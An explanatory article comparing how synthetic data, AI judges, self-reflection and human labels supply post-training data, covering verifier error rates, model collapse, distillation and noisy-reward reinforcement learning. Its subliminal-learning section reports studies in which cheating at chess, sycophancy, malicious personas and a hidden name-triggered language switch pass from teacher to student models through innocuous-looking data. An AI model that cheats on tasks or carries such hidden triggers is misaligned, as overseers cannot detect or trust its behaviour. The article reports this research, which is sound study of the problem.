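# When AI models can generate or verify training data: synthetic data, AI feedback, self-reflection and human labels compared

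## Four sources of training data and the two jobs a model can do

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives a model knowledge and fluency but doesn't teach it to reliably answer questions. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers or judgments about which answers are good. At first, people supplied nearly all of this post-training data. Language models now supply a large share, sometimes for a smaller model and sometimes for themselves. Whether this works depends on how well a model can write examples and judge them.

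### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest stage. Each example is a prompt with a response, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that good responses are expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct response to imitate.

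Preference pairs get around some of this. A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which one somebody preferred. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. In the standard version, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

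P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift towards answers that score well and that people dislike. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a popular shortcut that trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model.)

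Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance against an answer key in mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, introduced the name, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models. The usual algorithm compares each sampled answer with the others in its group, so the model learns nothing when every answer in the group is wrong.

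### Who writes and who judges

Producing any of this data involves writing candidate examples and deciding whether they are good. A *generator* is a model that writes candidates. A *verifier* is a program, model or person that accepts, rejects, scores or ranks them. A language model used as a verifier is a *judge*. An *external check* is a verifier whose verdict comes from something other than a model's opinion, such as an answer key, a test run or a proof checker. When one model supplies examples or scores for another, the first is the *teacher* and the second is the *student*.

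The four routes differ in who takes which job.

| Route | Who writes the example | Who judges it | What goes into training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic data | A generator, often stronger than the student | A filter, a judge or an external check; sometimes nobody | A prompt and a response to imitate |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | Usually the model in training | A judge | A preference pair, or a score |
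| Self-reflection | The model in training | The same model, which criticises its draft and rewrites it | A prompt and the rewritten response |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Usually the model in training | People | A preference pair |

The categories overlap. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* defines synthetic data as any training data generated at least partly by an AI model. This definition also covers AI feedback and self-reflection, so it helps to reserve the term for examples that a model wrote and a student model imitates.

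RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) also relies partly on models, despite its name. A model writes the responses that people compare. Once the reward model has been trained, it does the scoring, as *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes. The feedback is human in that people provided the labels used to train the reward model.

### One prompt through all four

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks why ibuprofen might be a problem.

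With synthetic data, a teacher model explains that both drugs raise the risk of bleeding, that ibuprofen can also irritate the stomach lining, and that a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller. A judge may check the response for errors. The training example is the prompt paired with this one response, which the student learns to reproduce. If the teacher adds that small doses are harmless and nobody catches the error, the student learns to reproduce that too.

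With AI feedback, the model in training writes two answers. Answer A explains the bleeding risk, and answer B says the combination is fine as long as the patient takes it with food. A judge model compares them, perhaps with an instruction to prefer the safer answer for the patient, and picks A. The training example consists of the prompt, both answers and the judge's choice. The judge has to detect what is wrong with B, but it doesn't have to be able to write A, because none of its own prose goes into the training example.

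Self-reflection might start from B alone. The developer's script prompts the model to list anything false or dangerous in its answer, then to rewrite the answer using that list. The developer trains the model on the original prompt and the rewrite, leaving out the draft. If nothing the model learned earlier contradicts B, the model will miss the error and repeat it in more polite wording.

In RLHF, A and B go to a person. The datum has the same form as in AI feedback, and a reward model could train on either without any change to the code. But the verdict depends a good deal on which person. A crowdworker with no medical training might well choose B for its reassuring tone. A pharmacist should not, though a pharmacist's time costs more. (The pharmacist could also write an answer from scratch, which would give a human demonstration for supervised fine-tuning.)

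An external check can't grade a free-form explanation of this topic, but it can grade a narrower question that has an answer key, such as "Does ibuprofen raise the bleeding risk for a patient on warfarin, yes or no?" Liu and colleagues mention a medical project in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decides whether an answer is correct and returns a yes-or-no reward. That reward has the same format as a verifiable one, but it still depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

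A developer who wants to use a model to generate or verify training data needs to know whether it can produce good examples and whether it can recognise them. Synthetic data depends mainly on the model's ability to produce good examples, with recognition used as a filter. AI feedback depends on recognition, although a model learns little about good answers from a pair of answers that are both bad. Self-reflection requires one model to do both jobs, while in RLHF people judge which answers are good.

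The questions are worth asking separately because a model that succeeds at one may fail at the other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 misgraded answers to an elementary math problem because those answers misled it, although it solved the problem correctly when asked directly.

### Good enough for what?

The answer to each question depends on the task as well as the model. A generator that fails nine times in ten can still fill a dataset if a test suite catches the bad programs, though it takes more sampling. The drug explanation has no test suite, so the same failure rate would make the data dangerous.

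In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, write training data for itself. They started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, prompted GPT-3 for more, filtered out near-duplicates and malformed items, and ended with about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction made sense in 92% of cases, but the output was acceptable in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%.

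Fine-tuning on this dataset, which is poor by most standards, raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (the score measures word overlap with reference answers). The data seems to have helped because, before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so even a wrong answer in the right format was an improvement. A model that already follows instructions would have much less to gain from such data and could easily get worse.

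Some direct evidence for that kind of loss comes from training on human data. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference data and measured how often a judge preferred each model's response to a reference response. On summarization, two of the models started near zero, and small amounts of human data barely moved them. The third, Qwen-2.5-7B, started at 41%. Training on 230 human-labelled examples cut that to 20%, and it took about 6,000 examples to return to 41%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage a skill before there is enough data to improve it, and that the other two models had no comparable skill to lose.

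Then there is the alternative. GPT-3's score of 39.9 after training on its own output looks good beside the 37.9 that Wang and colleagues got by fine-tuning it on data from PromptSource, an existing collection of human-written instruction data that had taken a great deal of labelling work. It looks worse beside the 49.5 that GPT-3 reached with the benchmark's own training tasks. Half-wrong synthetic data was a sensible choice for somebody who had no closely matched human data, and an inferior one for somebody who did. (Using both gave 51.6.)

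### How models came to do this work

Human data came first, and the reference point is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (about 13,000 prompts) and rank model outputs to train a reward model (33,000 prompts). The final reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

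Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that models became reliable enough to write or supervise training data at about GPT-4's level, and that models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were not. This is more a practitioner's judgement than a measurement, but Zheng and colleagues did measure how well models judge answers. When they showed models pairs of similar answers and then swapped the order, GPT-3.5 gave a consistent verdict in 46.2% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.0%. Some inconsistency is to be expected, since people could not always tell those answers apart either. They also took 23 answers containing a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list, which fooled GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. On ordinary comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

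The threshold is less sharp than naming a single model implies. In 2022, GPT-3 generated useful training data for itself, and Bai and colleagues used models to judge harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. Lambert's claim is probably best read as being about dependability across many tasks. The work also no longer requires a frontier model. Banerjee and colleagues used an open generator with 8 billion parameters and an open judge with 32 billion.

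Price was another major reason to use AI preferences instead of human ones. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. Banerjee and colleagues similarly estimate about $1.30 for a human comparison, and $0.010 for a synthetic one on helpfulness or $0.019 on summarization. Their human figure covers only labour and is based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. At their prices, $100 buys 76 human comparisons on helpfulness or roughly 9,800 synthetic ones. Almost all of the synthetic cost came from judging, because they had the judge vote 32 times on every pair. For the helpfulness data, judging cost about $1,053 and writing the conversations cost $16.

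In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, human data never beat synthetic data at equal cost. With $13,000 to spend, human data did overtake the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarization. An AI judge scored the comparisons, which could favour models trained on another AI judge's verdicts. The researchers checked the scoring judge against two human annotators and found that it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other, though they checked only 50 comparisons per task. Larger models may behave differently.

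Although synthetic data is cheaper, it has not replaced human data everywhere. Lambert thinks it largely has for supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, and he regards model collapse (the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on their own output) as mostly avoidable. Academic studies find that AI preference data performs comparably to human preference data, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and their correct answers.

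A laboratory might pay a hundred times more for a human label to avoid the biases of AI labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are consistent but have biases that show up systematically in the trained model. How biased human preferences are depends heavily on how they were collected. One of the human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues tested infers preferences from Reddit scores, but Reddit users also vote for jokes and for comments that happen to be visible. Training on this dataset left all three models less helpful than they were without any training.

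## When a model can write the training data

GPT-3 improved by training on examples of which barely half were valid, so a generator's accuracy can't settle by itself whether its output is fit to train on. Four conditions come closer:

- Some of the generator's samples are correct. That is, its *hit rate*, the share of samples that are correct or acceptable, is above zero.
- The samples differ from one another.
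- The errors that get past the filter do no harm.
- The student can learn from the examples.

A generator that meets three of these can still produce a bad dataset.

### Sampling until something is right

Suppose a generator solves a hard mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 96%, and on average about three of the 64 will be correct. That is enough for a training set if an answer key or a test suite can identify them. Without such a check, the developer has to choose a sample at random, which will be wrong 95% of the time.

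The calculation doesn't hold if the 5% is an average over many problems. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others also has a 5% success rate, but making 64 attempts at each problem won't solve any more of them. Attempts may also resemble each other. If the model makes the same wrong first step nearly every time, 64 samples are equivalent to far fewer than 64 independent attempts.

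If a model never produces a correct answer, sampling more outputs doesn't help. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) built a tiny neural network with random weights and asked Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, to predict the network's four output numbers from its four input numbers. Qwen's pre-training data could not have described this arbitrary function, and before training, only three of the model's 3,000 outputs had the right format. After training on 50,000 correct input-output pairs, its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the right answers. The model could learn the task, but the answers had to come from another source, in this case the random network.

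### Writing from a source document

For factual questions, a developer can get more correct answers by putting a source passage in the prompt, such as the leaflet that comes with warfarin. The generator then writes a question and an answer that the passage supports. It can correctly answer whether ibuprofen is dangerous to take with warfarin, even if it would get this wrong without the leaflet. Errors are also easier to find, because a judge can compare each claim with the passage.

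Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, tested a recipe of this kind. They took 1,500 passages, 500 each from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote questions and answers from these passages. After removing malformed outputs, the researchers had 8,000 to 8,500 samples per model. They planted errors in about a fifth of the samples so they would know what a good filter should reject. A judge model then applied two filters. One compared the answer's claims with the passage, and the other scored general quality without access to the passage.

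The filters mostly rejected different samples. With the largest generator and the largest judge, 8.5% of samples failed only the passage check, 36.6% failed only the quality score, and 17.8% failed both, so just over a third passed both. For the two larger generators, the filters caught 82–90% of the planted samples that contradicted the passage or didn't match its domain, but only 24–42% of the planted faults in instruction quality.

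A quality score can't replace the passage check. On a separate benchmark that labels whether responses are faithful to their source, quality scoring alone rejected most of the faithful responses, passing between 14% and 45% of them depending on the judge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared two ways of handling rejected samples. One generated a new response from the same prompt. The other first diagnosed the fault and then adjusted the setup accordingly, for instance by giving the generator more context. With the 8-billion-parameter generator, the pipeline with diagnosis caught 89% of the planted errors, compared with 49% for the one with plain retries.

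Filtering the data improved the student model less than using a larger generator did. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset and measured how much its answers overlapped in wording with reference answers. Without any filtering, replacing the smallest generator with the largest raised the score from 0.523 to 0.573. Applying both filters added 0.016 for the smallest generator and only 0.003 for each of the others, a gain small enough to be noise.

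Word overlap is a weak test of whether the surviving errors were harmless, since an answer with the wrong date for a contract shares nearly every word with the right answer. All of the models also came from one family, so the balance between generator size and filtering could differ in other families.

### Stronger teachers and self-written data

A source document supplies facts, but skills such as mathematical reasoning or programming usually come from a stronger model. Developers call training on a stronger model's output *distillation*. According to Lambert, a laboratory may train a large model that it never releases and use it to produce data for the models it does release.

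Distillation datasets have grown a lot, mainly because the examples have become longer. Lambert compares Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 dataset with 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. The number of prompts grew 23-fold, while the average example grew from roughly 190 tokens to over 8,000, because a reasoning dataset includes the working as well as the answer. Companies that sell access to closed models have stopped returning this working, which has pushed developers towards using open models as teachers.

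When a model generates its own training data, nothing in that data is new to it. If it trains on random samples of its output without a filter, the updates cancel out on average, leaving only sampling noise, because each answer appears in the data as often as the model already produces it. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a filter that keeps the good samples or a prompt that gets better output than usual from the model. Self-Instruct relied largely on the prompt, which gave GPT-3 example tasks to follow as it generated the data. Training on that data then taught GPT-3 to respond in the same way without the examples.

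A low rate of correct answers is a bigger problem when a model writes its own training data than when a stronger teacher model writes it, because the teacher can show the student how to solve problems it would never solve alone. Training on its own data mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it already sometimes gets right.

### Learning from the teacher's text and from the student's own

Even flawless examples may not teach the student what it needs. In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer fine-tunes the student on the teacher's text. At each position, the student learns to predict the teacher's next token from the text so far. A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The student then learns that "bleeding" was the most likely word and "bruising" a close second, whereas from the text alone it would learn only that the teacher wrote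 "bleeding".

Both versions suffer from *exposure bias*. The student is trained to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it continues its own text. One mistake can put it in a situation that the training examples never covered, which makes another mistake more likely.

Research on imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, offers a way to estimate the damage. Suppose the student departs from the teacher with probability ε at each step, and a response has L steps. In the worst case, the student never recovers from its first slip, so a slip at step t spoils the remaining L − t steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives a total of roughly

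ε × L² / 2

If ε is one in 10,000 and the response has 1,000 tokens, slips spoil about 50 tokens on average, and doubling the length roughly quadruples that number. If the student could recover from every slip immediately, the average would be only ε × L, or 0.1 tokens, and it would grow in proportion to length.

*On-policy distillation* tries to teach this recovery. The student writes a response, and the developer runs the teacher over the same text to see how likely it would have been to choose each token. The score for a token is

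log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is about −3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher gives it 50%, the score is about +1.6. The scoring continues after the student makes a mistake, so the student learns how the teacher would carry on from there. Teacher-written text rarely shows this, because the teacher makes different mistakes.

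Lambert cautions that the mathematics is only an analogy for language models, because the original result counts outright disagreements between the learner and the expert, while distillation compares probabilities. He thinks the practical success of on-policy methods supports the intuition, and he lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that used newer forms of distillation. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developers trained separate expert teachers and then combined their skills in one student.

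On-policy distillation also avoids the problem of a low hit rate. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. In on-policy distillation, the teacher in effect verifies the student's writing by scoring every token, so even a wrong answer provides a signal.

On-policy training may make the student's answers less varied. Training on teacher-written text pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. On-policy training penalises it only for what it writes itself, so it can score well by settling on a few of the teacher's most likely answers. Lambert notes that the two models also need to share a tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens). This is partly why the method works well within a laboratory's own family of models.

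### Model collapse

Some loss of variety may not matter in one round of training, but it becomes a concern when each new model trains on the output of the last. Researchers usually call the resulting decline *model collapse*, though they disagree about what counts as collapse.

Variety disappears when samples miss rare answers. Suppose an unusual answer makes up one in a thousand correct answers. A random sample of 1,000 correct answers will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that copies the frequencies in a sample without that answer gives it a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can get it back. If the chain continues for long enough, only one answer remains.

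*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention when it appeared in *Nature*. The researchers' 2023 paper distinguished early collapse, in which models lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which different kinds of data blur together. In one experiment in that paper, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output.

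Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the results were milder than the name suggests. The models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. The models did get worse, and later ones started to produce text that the first model would never have written, but they were still far from useless.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each round of synthetic data replaces everything before it. They trained chains of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of very simple short stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose from round to round. When the researchers added the new stories to the originals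 and to all earlier rounds, error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

The benefit came only partly from having more data. When synthetic datasets grew just as fast but left out the original stories, error still rose, though more slowly. A lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often, made error rise faster. This fits the idea that lost variety is part of the problem.

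Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved, for a simple linear model, that keeping old data limits the total error. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, round i adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. If the synthetic dataset grows but the real data is gone, round i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total again grows without limit.

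Models can still get worse even when their error is bounded. In the same paper's experiment with images of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation can prevent collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others collapse severely despite it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on an accumulating mixture can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone.

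Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows forever, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same paper's results as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

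The most alarming claims also depend on what researchers measure. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. This is a much less serious problem than a model getting worse with every round of training.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect that future models will lose some rare cases but won't fail catastrophically, because real data stays in the mix and data quality is improving. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this is not an independent assessment of them. Still, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that recursion alone doesn't determine stability, which also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026)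 is more pessimistic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, though it too lists accumulation as a remedy.

Filtering is the other main remedy. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good synthetic examples can prevent collapse, and analyses when this works. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), researchers have found in experiments that training on a verified subset of synthetic data can work much better than training on unfiltered synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset.

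However, a filter based on narrow data can worsen the collapse it is meant to prevent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that have little data and work in isolation, so each judges synthetic examples by its own limited records. A hospital in this position might reject accurate descriptions of patients unlike its own. This selection removes variety from the training data, which pushes the model towards collapse.

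Most post-training differs from these experiments. A developer might fine-tune a student once on a teacher's filtered answers rather than train a long chain of models. Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" for developers who mix in human data, use several teachers, remove duplicates and filter well. That seems too relaxed where rare cases matter most, because a model could forget an uncommon drug interaction while its average error still looked fine.

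### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. This is a problem for filtering, which relies on harmful examples looking different from harmless ones.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. The student often names cats, although it was fine-tuned only on number sequences.

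In later experiments, teachers passed on sycophancy, malicious personas and a habit of answering in a particular language. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, tried more complex traits. They trained a teacher to count letters and collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. Training a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a version of the experiment with a weaker effect, a student trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts didn't get better at counting.

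Students also picked up more worrying traits. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, which trained only on number sequences, did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and never for prompts with male names. The researchers also steered a teacher to cheat at a chess task. Its students, again trained on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases the students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as the numbers it wrote, which can make a large difference. A student of the random-network teacher explained 38% of the variation in the right answers when trained with probabilities, but none when trained on text alone.

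Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both started from the same pretrained base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. When teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs tends to move the student's weights in the same direction that the teacher's moved.

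Later evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer from Qwen to Llama. After training on a million sequences of numbers from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers.

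*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used much smaller models and found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it was usually far weaker than between models with a shared base. Among the Pythia students that showed an effect, the median gain in the probability of naming the target animal was 35 percentage points with a shared base and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed.

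Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model when they trained all its weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original rate of 8.9%.

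These findings matter most when a developer has doubts about the teacher's values. Suppose a model may have learned to cheat on its training tasks, and the developer wants it to write data for a successor built on the same base model. The successor could still pick up the habit even if the developer removed every example that mentions cheating and carefully read the rest.

Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's should help prevent the teacher's traits from passing to the student when the data consists of numbers written by the teacher. It may not help with ordinary prose, which has carried traits across model families in other studies. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, where the student wrote all the text itself, a preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

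A developer has to test the student as well as the teacher, including for traits that appear nowhere in the student's training data. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference at the beginning or at the end. The teachers ended up about equally biased, but those that had seen the preference at the end passed much more of the bias on to their students.

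## When a model can check the training data

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject a good example or accept a bad one. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of good candidates that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that it accepts. Subtracting the second from the first gives *Youden's index*:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance, such as a coin flip or a verifier that accepts everything. It is negative when a verifier accepts bad candidates more often than good ones.

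Researchers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people, which combines the two kinds of mistake into one number. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ratings and found 88.3% agreement. People rated 72% of the answers correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them 72% of the time and had a J of zero. The actual judge accepted 85% of the correct answers and about 3% of the incorrect ones, which gives a J of 0.82. In nearly all its mistakes, it rejected answers that people had rated correct.

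### How clean the filtered data is

A developer who filters a dataset mainly wants to know its *precision*, the share of accepted examples that are correct. This depends on the generator's hit rate, h, as well as on the verifier:

precision = h × TPR / (h × TPR + (1 − h) × FPR)

The top line counts examples that are correct and accepted, and the bottom line counts everything accepted.

Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and 30% of a generator's 1,000 candidates are correct. The judge accepts 270 of the 300 correct candidates and 140 of the 700 incorrect ones, so 66% of the accepted examples are correct. On a harder task where 5% of the candidates are correct, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct candidates and 190 of the 950 incorrect ones, so only 19% of the accepted examples are correct.

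The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the harder task has so many bad candidates that the fifth the judge wrongly accepts outnumber the good ones. Filtering raises the share of correct examples by 36 percentage points on the easier task and 14 on the harder one, where most of the filtered examples are still wrong. Researchers call this kind of gain the generation-verification gap.

Filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect examples by TPR/FPR, which is 4.5 here. Reaching 90% precision requires a multiplier of 21 at a 30% hit rate and 171 at a 5% hit rate. If the TPR stays at 0.9, the FPR must be about 4% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. At the 5% hit rate, accepting every correct candidate would raise precision only from 19% to 21%, while halving the FPR would raise it to 32%.

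Even the legal judge, with its much lower FPR, would produce data that is only about 58% correct at a 5% hit rate. This figure assumes that its error rates stay the same on harder questions, which is unlikely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows both rates to differ between kinds of output. A developer should therefore measure them on a pilot set (a small sample with trusted labels) from the same task rather than take them from a benchmark.

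### Reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier

Reinforcement learning can get more out of a poor verifier than a single round of filtering can. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how a noisy verifier affects GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The verifier gives each of a model's answers to a prompt a reward of 1 or 0. A good answer gets a 1 with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a bad answer with probability FPR (the false positive rate), so their average rewards differ by J = TPR − FPR. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the group of answers from each reward, then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Good answers then score J/σ higher than bad ones on average.

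Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rad and colleagues derive the resulting change in p:

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because GRPO learns from the contrast between good and bad answers, so it works only when a model produces some of each. The other appears because the same change to a model's internal scores moves a probability less when that probability is already near 0 or 1.

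Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero.
- If J is zero, training has no systematic effect.
- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

According to Rad and colleagues, when J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that halving J roughly doubles the training needed. That seems about right for prompts of medium difficulty, but their equation implies a larger increase for hard ones. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, training runs at 70% of the speed it would reach with a perfect verifier when half the answers are bad, and at 36% when 95% are.

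They tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using about 10,000 Python problems with test suites. They treated the test result as the truth and flipped it at random to set the error rate. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of validation problems on its first attempt.

| TPR | FPR | J | Solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
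| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the theory in every row. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. But the experiment doesn't confirm that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same performance, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

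The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that verifiers with the same J can give different results. The strict verifier, which accepted 30% of good programs and no bad ones, did better than the lenient one, which accepted all good programs and 70% of bad ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the end of training, but by that formula the lenient verifier should do better. The equation for earlier training fits the result. When 87% of answers are bad, as they were at the start, the strict verifier's rewards vary much less, so σ is smaller and the push towards good answers is more than twice as strong.

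If the model never solves a prompt, p is 1, the factor (1 − p)² is zero, and nothing changes, even if a noisy verifier rewards some of the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that such training strengthens reasoning the model already has and can't reliably add more. However, the equation treats each prompt separately. In practice, training on easier prompts might help a model solve a harder one for the first time.

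Their result on the endpoint also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual penalty, training stops where the push from the rewards balances the penalty. A noisier verifier gives a weaker push, so noise does affect the final accuracy.

### Random errors and repeated errors

The theory rests on a strong assumption about how verifiers fail: all bad answers have the same chance of being accepted, and all good answers have the same chance of being rejected. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption explicitly for a similar model in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

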